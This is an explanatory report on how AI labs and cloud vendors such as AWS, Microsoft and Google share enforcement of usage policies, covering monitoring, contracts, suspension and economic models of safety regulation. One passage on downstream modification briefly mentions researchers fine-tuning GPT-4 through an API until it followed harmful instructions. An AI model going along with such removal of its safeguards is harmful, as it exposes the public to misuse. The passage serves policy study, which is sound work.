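# Enforcing safe use of AI in businesses: the labs that build models compared with the vendors that resell them

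## How AI models reach businesses and what enforcement involves

Businesses use large AI models to write software, answer customers, search documents and carry out entire office tasks. A handful of companies, known in the industry as labs, train the most capable models. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. A business can buy directly from a lab or get the lab's model through a vendor. Vendors are established cloud or software companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Salesforce, that resell the model or build it into their own products. The business that buys is the customer, and its staff and the members of the public it serves are the end users.

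A model that can draft a letter can also help someone write malware or reject an insurance claim that no human has reviewed. Labs and vendors therefore forbid some uses and set conditions on others. Enforcement means making sure customers follow those rules. When a lab sells its own model directly, there is little doubt that the lab is responsible for enforcement. When a vendor resells the model, the lab, the vendor or both could enforce the rules, or each could leave it to the other.

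### Four routes from lab to customer

What a lab or a vendor can enforce depends on who runs the model, who signs the contract with the customer, and who can see the prompts (what users send) and the outputs (what the model returns).

A customer that buys directly from a lab deals with that lab for everything. For example, it opens an account with Anthropic and either uses the Claude apps or connects its own software to Claude through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic signs the contract, sends the bill, runs the model and handles the data.

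Other businesses prefer to buy through a cloud company they already use. More than 100,000 organisations were already on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, when OpenAI's models arrived there, and could start using them without a new supplier, bill or approval process, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). On Bedrock, AWS is the vendor. It operates the machines and software that serve Claude, sets the quotas and bills the customer, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS is also the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. It does not pass prompts or outputs to the model's maker, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

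Google sells Claude in much the same way through its Agent Platform. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google runs the service, invoices the customer and governs how data is handled. Microsoft does the same for OpenAI's models in Microsoft Foundry, its catalogue of models for business. It hosts them on its own cloud, Azure, and gives OpenAI no access to prompts or outputs. It is less clear whether Anthropic has access to prompts sent to Claude through Amazon and Google. In an archived version of its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic reserved the right to retain and review prompts to its most capable models even on those services, but AWS now states that no such sharing takes place on Bedrock.

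In a newer arrangement, customers buy access through a vendor but the lab operates the model. In May 2026 AWS (2026) announced Claude Platform on AWS, which customers reach through their AWS account but which Anthropic operates. AWS handles login and billing, so it sees identity and billing data. Anthropic processes the prompts, and customers accept its commercial terms as well as AWS's. The hardware may well be Amazon's, since Anthropic runs the service on AWS infrastructure, but for enforcement, who operates the model matters more than who owns the hardware. Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* reports that Google made a similar Anthropic-run option generally available in October 2026, alongside the one Google runs itself.

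In Microsoft Foundry, the company that runs a model and reviews its use depends on which model the customer picks. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and reviews their use. Anthropic operates Claude, whether it runs on Azure's computers or Anthropic's own, and reviews content that its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Microsoft's documentation also names Anthropic as the seller, although the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill.

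The last route is to buy a finished product with a model built in. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office programs, GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code, and Salesforce puts labs' models into its software for sales and customer service. The customer signs a contract with the vendor, which designs the product and chooses the models on offer. Who sees the prompts depends on how the vendor obtains each model. Microsoft (2024) promised business customers that it would not share their Copilot prompts and responses with third parties without permission. In September 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude alongside the OpenAI models in two parts of Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) warned that Microsoft's safeguards for its own copies of the OpenAI models did not necessarily protect data sent to Anthropic.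 Microsoft may have changed the arrangement since, but the episode shows that adding a model to an existing product can give another company access to customers' prompts.

Products built on a model can also lengthen the chain between the lab and the user. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, built its assistant Sidekick on Claude and bought Claude through Google Cloud. Both Shopify and Google therefore stand between a merchant who uses Sidekick and the lab that made Claude.

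| Route | Examples | Who operates the model | Who contracts with the customer | Who can see prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Claude API, Claude apps | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Vendor-run cloud service | Claude on Bedrock, Google-managed Claude, OpenAI models in Foundry | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Lab-run service on a vendor's cloud | Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Foundry | Lab | Lab for the model, vendor for the cloud account | Lab |
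| Inside a vendor's product | Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Salesforce | Depends on how the vendor obtains the model | Vendor | The vendor, and the model's operator if that is another company |

### Where labs and vendors overlap

A company can be both a lab and a vendor. Google trains the Gemini models and sells them on its own cloud alongside Claude. Amazon trains the Nova models, and Microsoft trains the MAI models. An insurer that buys Gemini from Google is buying directly from a lab, but if it buys Google-managed Claude, Google is the vendor and oversees the use of a competitor's model.

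Labs now sell through several rival cloud providers at once. OpenAI had an exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft until it revised the deal in spring 2026. On 1 June Amazon made two OpenAI models generally available on Bedrock, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). The more capable GPT-6 Astra followed on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Microsoft began to offer the same model in Foundry that month through a limited access programme. On 21 October OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud. Google started with an invitation-only trial, in which approved customers could develop and test software but not put it into live use, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reported. By late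 2026 all three large clouds offered OpenAI's models, though access through Google was much more limited than through the other two.

One model can therefore have several endpoints, the network addresses at which different companies serve it. A different company may monitor each one, and a customer refused at one endpoint can try another.

### The five tasks of enforcement

Enforcement involves setting the rules, knowing who the customer is, seeing how the model is used, acting on violations, and bearing the cost of harm. These five tasks need not fall to the same company. For example, an insurer might buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock and build a claims assistant that reads the claim form, policy wording, photographs and repair estimates, and then recommends paying the claim in full, paying part of it or rejecting it. The insurer's claims handlers use the assistant, and the results affect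 its policyholders.

Rules come mainly in a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model or service. The insurer has bought from AWS, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still applies to it, because the policy covers customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, as well as the end users of products that contain Claude. Some rules ban uses outright, such as malware, weapons and fraud. Others set conditions on legitimate but risky uses, such as deciding insurance claims. A qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation must review it before the insurer acts on it, and the insurer must tell the policyholder that AI played a part. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives the human review for paying a claim in full, but not for paying a reduced amount. The conditions do not apply if the assistant only summarises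 the file for a handler who then decides. AWS also has its own terms, and the insurer can add stricter rules for its staff.

Whether a request is acceptable often depends on who is asking. A security firm testing its own network and an attacker breaking into someone else's may type the same words. Anthropic asks customers signing up for Claude Platform on AWS for their organisation's name, type, country and intended use, and customers deploying Claude in Foundry for the first time choose an industry from a list. Customers supply these answers themselves and can lie. For some work in computer security and the life sciences, Anthropic also has a verification programme through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. On Bedrock, AWS holds the insurer's account and payment record. AWS may be able to tell from these that the customer is a real insurance company, but not what the company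 is building. The insurer knows the names of the handlers and policyholders, and neither AWS nor Anthropic has any obvious need for them.

Companies rely on two kinds of tool to see how customers use AI models. A safety classifier is an automated system that reads prompts and outputs and flags or blocks those that break the rules, usually while the request is still in progress. Abuse monitoring is slower, with automated systems or people reviewing a customer's use over time. The slower check exists because, as Anthropic argues in *Covered Models*, some misuse shows up only across many requests. For example, someone planning an attack on a computer network could ask twenty questions, each harmless on its own.

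For example, Microsoft uses filters to check each prompt and output in real time for the OpenAI models it hosts. Separately, algorithms look for signs of repeated abuse. If they find any, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Other AI models review the sample by default, and authorised Microsoft employees step in where necessary. Those employees may open only material that the system has already flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern.

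Many businesses do not want their prompts stored, and those that handle medical claims have good reason. The usual solution is zero data retention, which means the company running the model keeps neither the prompt nor the output after answering a request, usually with some exceptions. Classifiers can still work because they act on each request as it passes through, but it becomes harder to spot misuse that only shows across many requests. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review, and acknowledges that its abuse detection may then be less accurate.

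For the insurer, what AWS keeps and reviews depends largely on the model. If the insurer uses Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, AWS does not retain the prompts. If it uses the stronger Claude Fable 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have staff review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. In all these cases, any stored material stays with AWS.

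Even complete records would not expose every violation. If a claims handler asks the assistant to write a fraudulent email to a policyholder, a classifier has a fair chance of catching it from the prompt. But if the insurer, to save money, stops having handlers review rejections and lets the assistant send them out, the prompts and outputs may look the same as before. This breaks Anthropic's conditions, but the violation happens after the output has left the model. Neither AWS nor Anthropic could find it by reading the traffic, though an employee, an insurance regulator or an angry policyholder might.

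A provider can respond to a violation by blocking one request or by closing an account. Anthropic's sanctions include warnings, throttling (slowing or capping a customer's requests), suspension and termination. AWS first emails the address on the customer's account to ask about the suspected use, and it may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or does not reply. AWS runs the service that the insurer buys, so Anthropic would presumably need AWS to cut the insurer off. If the insurer used Claude Platform on AWS instead, Anthropic could do it alone. In either case, suspending the insurer over its automatic rejections would also stop the assistant from approving valid claims, and a company may hesitate to suspend a large customer because it could lose that customer's business.

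The remaining issue is who pays for harm. Suppose the assistant wrongly rejects a claim for storm damage, no handler checks it, and the family spends the winter with a leaking roof. The family would naturally seek compensation from the insurer, which may then seek it from AWS or Anthropic. AWS tells Bedrock customers that they are responsible for their own and their end users' inputs and for the outputs. Anthropic makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the decision. Contracts can shift losses through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims, and can limit them through a liability cap, a ceiling on what one party can recover from the other. But if the family never learns that software made the decision and so never complains, these terms don't help them and they pay for the roof themselves.

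## What economic and legal theory predicts

If the insurer's assistant wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer, AWS and Anthropic could each have done something to prevent it. Legal scholars and economists studied such problems long before AI, because many accidents and frauds have more than one party who could have stopped them. Most of their work concerns who should pay for harm, but it also bears on who should enforce the rules, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

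### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, gave the best-known answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the losses it would prevent. It would matter less where the law put the cost if everyone could bargain easily, because the others could pay the cheapest avoider to act, but an insurer's policyholders, for example, don't negotiate with a vendor such as AWS.

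Suppose that wrongly rejected claims cost the insurer's policyholders £100,000 a year, and that the insurer could prevent most of these errors by paying a claims handler £30,000 a year to review every rejection. AWS and Anthropic cannot tell from the traffic whether anyone reviewed the rejections, and finding out another way would cost them far more. On these invented figures, the insurer is the cheapest cost avoider.

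The answer is different for malware because the attacker will not take precautions and the victims can only partly protect themselves. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse requests for malware, and that training applies on every cloud that sells the model. A vendor that wanted the same protection would have to build its own, with less knowledge of the model. But AWS already has the customer's account and payment record, so it can check who the customer is more easily than Anthropic can.

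The cheapest avoider therefore depends on the harm and on the precaution, and sometimes several companies must act to prevent a harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law here. If several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to do too little. The book's example is a human supervisor who approves the last step and takes all the blame for a component someone else designed badly. A claims handler who signs off a bad recommendation is in much the same position. Making the insurer pay for everything would give it a good reason to hire handlers, but would give Anthropic little reason to reduce the errors those handlers have to catch.

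### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

Some wrongdoers need another company's help. An accountant, for example, can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to certify false accounts. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called such parties gatekeepers and asked when the law should make them liable for failing to act. He set four conditions, which labs and vendors meet to different degrees.

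The case for making a third party police misconduct requires that penalties on the wrongdoer be too weak to deter it. A fraudster who opens an account from abroad with a stolen card has little to fear from a court, so there is a good case for making someone else stop the fraud. An insurer has a licence, an address and money, so a regulator can fine it directly for skipping human review. That leaves much less reason to make AWS or Anthropic police it. Whether this condition is met depends on who the misuser is, so the result is the same for labs and vendors.

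The gatekeeper must also lack a strong enough incentive of its own to prevent the misuse. Labs and vendors both earn money when customers use a model, and much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, so both may do too little to prevent it. But a lab's name is on the model wherever it is sold, so a scandal may hurt the lab more than a vendor with many other models to offer. How strong these incentives are in practice is an empirical question that Kraakman's theory cannot answer.

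Kraakman's most demanding condition is that the gatekeeper can reliably stop the misuse, even if the misuser is determined and can shop elsewhere. AWS can close a Bedrock account, but the same customer may be able to get the same OpenAI model through Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI can train refusals into the model for every endpoint, but to bar one customer everywhere, it would need AWS and Microsoft to tell it who the customer is or to act on a shared list. Neither a lab nor a vendor can stop the customer from switching to another lab's model. A refusal therefore works best if the misuser needs one of the few most capable models and every company that sells them refuses.

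Finally, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. A vendor that runs the model already has the prompts and outputs, while the lab would have to obtain copies to check them. But the lab knows the model's weaknesses, and it can spread the cost of developing one safety classifier across all its sales channels. It may be cheapest for the lab to build the classifier and the vendor to run it.

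Detecting misuse takes engineering work and can also do harm. Strangers may read confidential medical claims, and classifiers may block honest businesses. A company that faced heavy liability for missing misuse, but none for refusing good customers, would probably refuse too many of them.

Under Kraakman's conditions, whoever operates the model is a plausible gatekeeper for misuse that is visible in the traffic, while the lab is the better gatekeeper for misuse that training can prevent. Neither is a good gatekeeper for the insurer's unreviewed rejections.

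### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and co-authors made a more direct case for the vendor, proposing that companies that rent out computing power stand between governments and AI developers and help apply the rules. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the four roles they proposed: securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. A cloud company would protect AI systems from theft, keep records of who used its computers, check what customers told it about their work, and cut off those who broke the rules.

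The proposal fits the training of large models well because few customers need thousands of chips for months, and a cloud company can identify them. Ansari thinks that cloud companies could take on similar duties when customers use finished models, but points out that the work is different. A service such as Bedrock handles a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. Checking each request also intrudes on privacy far more than recording that a company has trained a model.

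The main objection to enforcement through cloud companies is that a misuser can download an open-weight model and run it without AWS, Microsoft or Google. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some labs publish theirs. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Ansari cites arguments that capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, and warnings that restricting access may just move the risk elsewhere.

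The objection weakens the case for labs as well as vendors. A lab that publishes its model's weights can no longer suspend anyone who runs them, and users can remove the refusals it trained into the model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples. As Ansari notes, controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning. If someone misusing the altered model runs it on a server rented from AWS, AWS can still close the account, though it may not know what the server is doing.

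Ansari also assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found commercial technology already in use for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Checks by a cloud provider are more useful against a small-time fraudster who wants a strong model but has no computer that can run it.

### How a rule for one company can make another do less

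Calabresi's and Kraakman's tests help decide which company should have a given duty, but a duty placed on one company may change what the other does. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. They found that a weak safety requirement on the downstream company alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement.

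In their model, a lab makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular field. The specialist might be a software company that turns the system into a tool for summarising doctors' notes. Each can spend money on performance and on safety, which includes anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, from extra training to filters in the finished product. Salesforce fits the specialist's role better than AWS does when AWS serves Claude unchanged, although AWS's classifiers would also count as safety spending.

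The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the lab's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The lab decides whether to take part and how safe to make its model.
3. The specialist decides whether to take part and how much safety to add.
4. They sell the product and share the revenue in fixed proportions. If either stayed out, both get nothing.

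Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) worked through a simpler version in their first draft, with safety as the only thing to invest in. Call the safety level of the lab's model β₀ and that of the finished product β₁. Each player's payoff, or utility, is its share of the revenue minus what it spends:

Lab's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the lab's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The squares make each further improvement cost more than the last. The specialist pays only for what it adds to the lab's work.

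Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the lab and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds safety until the cost of a little more equals the extra revenue it would receive, which happens at 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator then requires finished products to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The lab now knows that the specialist cannot sell anything below 0.4. If the lab spends nothing on safety, the specialist has to build all 0.4 itself. That costs the specialist 0.16 and brings in 0.2, so it keeps 0.04, which is better than dropping out. The lab also receives 0.2, which beats its previous 0.1875, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

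Without the rule, this would not have been worthwhile, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the lab would have received only 0.125. The rule lets the lab rely on the specialist to do more.

With these numbers, any floor above 0.375 and below 0.5 backfires. Below 0.375, the lab earns more by continuing to invest. At 0.5 or above, the specialist has to deliver at least as much safety as the market did without a rule. The same formulas give the results of other rules:

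| Rule | Safety of lab's model | Safety of finished product | Lab's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.3 for the lab | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Floor of 1 for the specialist | 0.293 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the lab and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

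A strong safety floor for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the lab then invests only enough to keep the specialist in the deal, and takes all the profit. If the regulator also sets a floor of 0.5 for the lab, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they would without regulation.

The lab and the specialist could not have reached this result by promising each other to invest more. Once the lab had spent its money, the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise. The lab would expect that and hold back. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe rules for both companies as a commitment device, because each can invest knowing that the other must too.

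The paper also gives an example with one lab and three specialists, such as a healthcare provider, a law firm and a financial company. The lab makes a single model for all three, so if it cuts back on safety, they all start with a less safe model. In the first draft, a safety floor for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields and in total. In the version published in July 2026, Laufer and colleagues report lower safety in all three. A floor for the lab alone raised safety slightly in every field, and floors for both kept that gain and further improved the least safe field. These examples use invented numbers, so neither count is an estimate of how often real rules would reduce safety.

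### What the result depends on

The result does not depend on the particular numbers above. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues proved that, when costs take this squared form, every game in which both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation has some weak floor that backfires. If the companies would have spent nothing on safety, a floor could not reduce that spending.

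Letting the companies renegotiate their shares once they know the rule does not help either. In the first draft's example, with a floor of 0.49, the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The lab gets about 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls from 0.5 to 0.49. However, the lab's share does affect how wide a range of floors reduces safety. If the share is fixed at a tenth in the simple example, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 do so.

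Other assumptions matter more for real labs and vendors. One is that the specialist can replace any safety that the lab leaves out. Salesforce can add a filter to its product, but it cannot retrain Claude. If some of the required safety could come only from the lab, a lab that left it out would have no product to sell, so a rule for the finished product would put pressure on the lab too.

In the model, an accident also costs the lab nothing beyond its share of the revenue. A lab that expected lawsuits or bad publicity would have less to gain from cutting back. The model also has only one lab. If several competed, a specialist could choose the one that left it the least work. The paper leaves the effects of competition open.

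Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, took up part of that question and got a different answer. In this model, one lab sells to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The lab first invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for business. A safety floor at or below the level the agencies would have reached anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the lab's investment.

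Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model having simpler costs and no downstream competition or bargaining over fees. The timing of the negotiations probably matters a lot. In Tsoy's model, the lab agrees its fee after investing, so if it leaves more safety work to the agencies, its AI model is worth less to them and they pay less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the lab's share is settled in advance, and its income depends on how safe the finished product is, whoever paid for the safety.

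Tsoy still expects the lab to invest too little in many cases. The lab's safety work benefits every agency, and the agencies as a group might gladly pay for more of it. But each negotiates alone, and the lab collects only part of the benefit. The lab invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, the unit of text by which companies usually price API access. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

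Neither model measures real companies. Laufer and colleagues describe theirs as a way to find out what can happen, and did not fit it to data from any lab or vendor. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. Nobody has published the figures that would show which model better describes the relationship between, say, Anthropic and Salesforce. It would help to know how much of a lab's safety work a vendor could replace, and whether the lab would have to lower its price if it did less of that work.

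### Whether to regulate companies that adapt models

In both models, downstream companies can only add safety, but in reality they can also remove it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines the risks from companies and individuals that modify someone else's AI model. Modifications include fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software built around a model to give it tools or extra abilities. By this definition, Salesforce is probably a downstream developer, and the insurer that built its own claims assistant may be one too. AWS is not one if it serves Claude unchanged.

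Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training at fairly low cost. In one experiment, researchers secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it followed harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A company can also make a model more dangerous by making it more capable. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused real harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible.

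A lab cannot predict every change that others will make to its model. A downstream developer may not know how the lab trained the model, and may damage a safeguard without noticing. This is an argument for giving both of them duties. But there are many downstream developers, from individuals to multinationals. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Rules for every downstream developer would be hard to enforce and could burden small companies that pose little risk.

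Governments could instead require labs to limit what others can change. Williams and colleagues warn that this might make labs too restrictive, and that a regulator with power only over labs could not step in directly if the labs' measures failed. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and covering the risk of modification in any rules for labs. They say direct rules for downstream developers should come later, if at all, and should ideally apply only when a developer has made the risk unacceptable, or is likely to, and when regulating it as well as the lab would meaningfully reduce that risk.

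Others would put most of the responsibility on the company that deploys a model, because only that company knows the context. Laufer describes this view and then argues against it in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). A company that makes software for summarising clinical notes knows its field and can plan for human review and monitor errors. The lab cannot anticipate every clinical use. The insurer likewise knows whether its handlers review rejections.

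Laufer compares regulating only downstream companies to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they expect the restaurants to catch any problems. This reply depends on the backfiring model, which Tsoy's results give some reason to doubt, but Laufer's other reply does not. The clinical software company cannot easily find weaknesses it inherited from the lab's AI model, however well it knows its doctors. Its knowledge of the context is a good reason to hold it responsible for how its product is used, but not to excuse the lab from testing the model.

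A vendor that only resells a model knows less about the model than the lab does and less about its use than the customer does. AWS, for example, knows less about Claude than Anthropic does and less about insurance claims than an insurer does. But the vendor controls the service, so it is well placed to act on a violation, although it may need the lab or the customer to help it recognise one.

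## What the contracts say about who may enforce the rules

A company that spots misuse also needs the legal right to act on it, which comes mainly from contracts. A business that gets its model through a vendor often has contracts with both the vendor and the lab. The insurer that uses Claude on Bedrock buys it from Anthropic, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, though it may well think the seller is AWS because it has an AWS account and pays an AWS bill. By using the model, the insurer agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms as well as AWS's.

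These are standard terms, and a large insurer may be able to negotiate different ones. Labs and vendors also have contracts with each other but keep most of the text secret. For example, outsiders can see what AWS has promised Anthropic only where either company mentions it to customers.

### Who sells the model

Models in the same catalogue can have different sellers. On Bedrock, the Canadian lab Cohere sells its own models, as Anthropic does, but AWS sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained. The only extra terms for Qwen are Alibaba's standard open-source licences. These don't list forbidden uses, so the only usage policy a Qwen customer has to follow is AWS's.

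Microsoft has another arrangement for Grok, a model made by the lab xAI. It sells Grok in Foundry under its own agreement with the customer, but makes xAI a third-party beneficiary, which means xAI may enforce its acceptable use policy even though it did not sign the contract. In theory, xAI could sue a Foundry customer for breaking the policy. But a lab that discovered serious misuse would probably prefer to have the account closed that day, and it would need Microsoft to do that.

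### Whose rules apply

The insurer has to follow both Anthropic's Usage Policy and AWS's acceptable use policy, which covers everything customers do on AWS's cloud. The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic allows customers to use Claude on Bedrock only if they also comply with AWS's policies. In its service terms of 11 May 2026, AWS reserved the right to scan automatically for breaches of its own usage policy and of a lab's.

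AWS looks for breaches of the lab's policy but leaves exceptions to the lab. AWS advises public-sector customers to check the lab's policy before building, and warns that some restrictions are absolute while the lab may relax others on request. For example, Anthropic bans the use of Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate. A police force that wanted to do this on Bedrock would have to ask Anthropic, which can agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

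A customer that switches models may have to follow different rules. Kevin Klyman, an AI policy researcher, collected the usage policies of 30 developers for *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) and counted 127 different restrictions. Klyman warned that this variety could fragment the rules across the supply chain. Bedrock's catalogue, for example, includes models from Cohere, which forbids customers to benchmark them or use them in ways that damage its reputation, and Qwen models, whose licences contain neither restriction. An insurer choosing a model for its claims assistant could therefore break the rules by comparing Cohere's models with others.

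When the lab and the vendor are the same company, the customer deals only with that company's policies. A customer that buys Gemini from Google, for example, is subject to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bans uses that facilitate violent extremism, self-harm and crime, among other things.

### Who may cut off a customer

The *Commercial Terms of Service* let Anthropic suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, is breaking the rules. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but not necessarily in advance. Its Usage Policy sets a lower threshold, reserving the right to suspend or terminate users it merely suspects. It is unclear which standard would apply in a dispute. To end the contract, Anthropic must usually give 30 days' notice, and if the reason is a breach, the customer can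 use that time to fix it.

AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for reasons that include fraud, a security risk, a serious breach of the agreement, and use that could expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability (AWS, 2026). It can terminate the agreement at once if the problem cannot be fixed, or if the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. AWS usually emails Bedrock customers to ask about suspected misuse, but its customer agreement does not require it to wait for an answer. Google Cloud can also suspend customers immediately upon notice, according to ConductAtlas.

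Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, and AWS accepts none for its service being unavailable. If AWS wrongly suspended the insurer and claims piled up for a week, the insurer would probably have to bear the cost. A provider's main reason not to suspend a customer hastily is therefore to keep its business, and that reason is weak when the customer is a start-up spending £50 a month.

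Anthropic's power over Bedrock customers depends on AWS. Under its September 2024 terms for Bedrock, Anthropic "may require that AWS suspend" a customer's access (Anthropic, 2024). *Anthropic on Vertex*, its terms from six months earlier for customers of Vertex AI, then Google's AI service, had the same wording about Google (Anthropic, 2024). The two sets of terms are among the few public sources on what the vendors had agreed to. If Anthropic told AWS to cut off the insurer, AWS apparently had to do it.

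The August 2025 version for Bedrock no longer mentions this. It lets Anthropic suspend customers itself, in the same words as the contract for direct customers, though Anthropic presumably still needs AWS to carry out the suspension. The change may just mean that Anthropic's lawyers wanted one standard contract. For example, the Bedrock version refers to Anthropic's API keys, the codes that identify its direct customers, although Bedrock customers log in through AWS. The public text now appears to give Anthropic more power than before, but is less clear about how that power works.

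Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids using a different account to get around a ban, or giving access to someone Anthropic has banned. A fraudster banned from the Claude API who then opened a Bedrock account would be breaking the rules again, but AWS would need to know about the ban to enforce it. In its May 2026 terms, AWS provided for sharing information about Bedrock customers with the lab, but did not mention the lab sharing information with AWS. For Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, the two companies may share account and usage information with each other.

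All these clauses allow a company to act, but none requires it to. If Anthropic learned that the insurer had stopped reviewing rejected claims, a policyholder could not use the contract to make Anthropic act. The contracts also don't show how often anyone uses these powers. Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores companies on how much they disclose. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria. Companies disclosed especially little about how people used their models and what effects this had. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a company that reports few suspensions has customers who follow the rules or is failing to check.

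### What vendors tell labs

To decide whether to suspend someone, a lab needs to know what they did. Until June 2026, the standard arrangement on the large clouds gave Anthropic very little of this information. Under the 2024 Bedrock terms, AWS gave Anthropic "usage data" so that Anthropic could monitor compliance with its usage policy. This included data such as how much a customer used Claude and whether the customer had submitted harmful content, but not prompts or outputs. The matching terms for Google's cloud gave only the volume of use as an example of usage data.

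If one of the insurer's claims handlers had used Claude on Bedrock to write phishing emails, Anthropic might have received an alert that the insurer's account had submitted something harmful, but it would not have seen the emails. A handler who pasted in a fraudster's email to ask whether it looked suspicious might have triggered the same alert, so Anthropic would have had to ask AWS or the insurer what had happened.

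Anthropic has a right to ask customers for information. Both the direct contract and the Bedrock versions require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests, including requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude. This clause could matter most for violations that don't show in the traffic, such as claims rejected without review. Anthropic could ask the insurer how it reviews rejected claims and who reviews them. The insurer would be in breach if it refused to answer, but it could still lie. Anthropic would also need some reason to ask.

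Cohere's terms for sales through vendors are more limited. Cohere may receive usage data, such as volume, from AWS to understand how its models are used and how well they perform, but checking compliance is not a stated purpose. Cohere sees a customer's content only if the customer shares it when asking for support.

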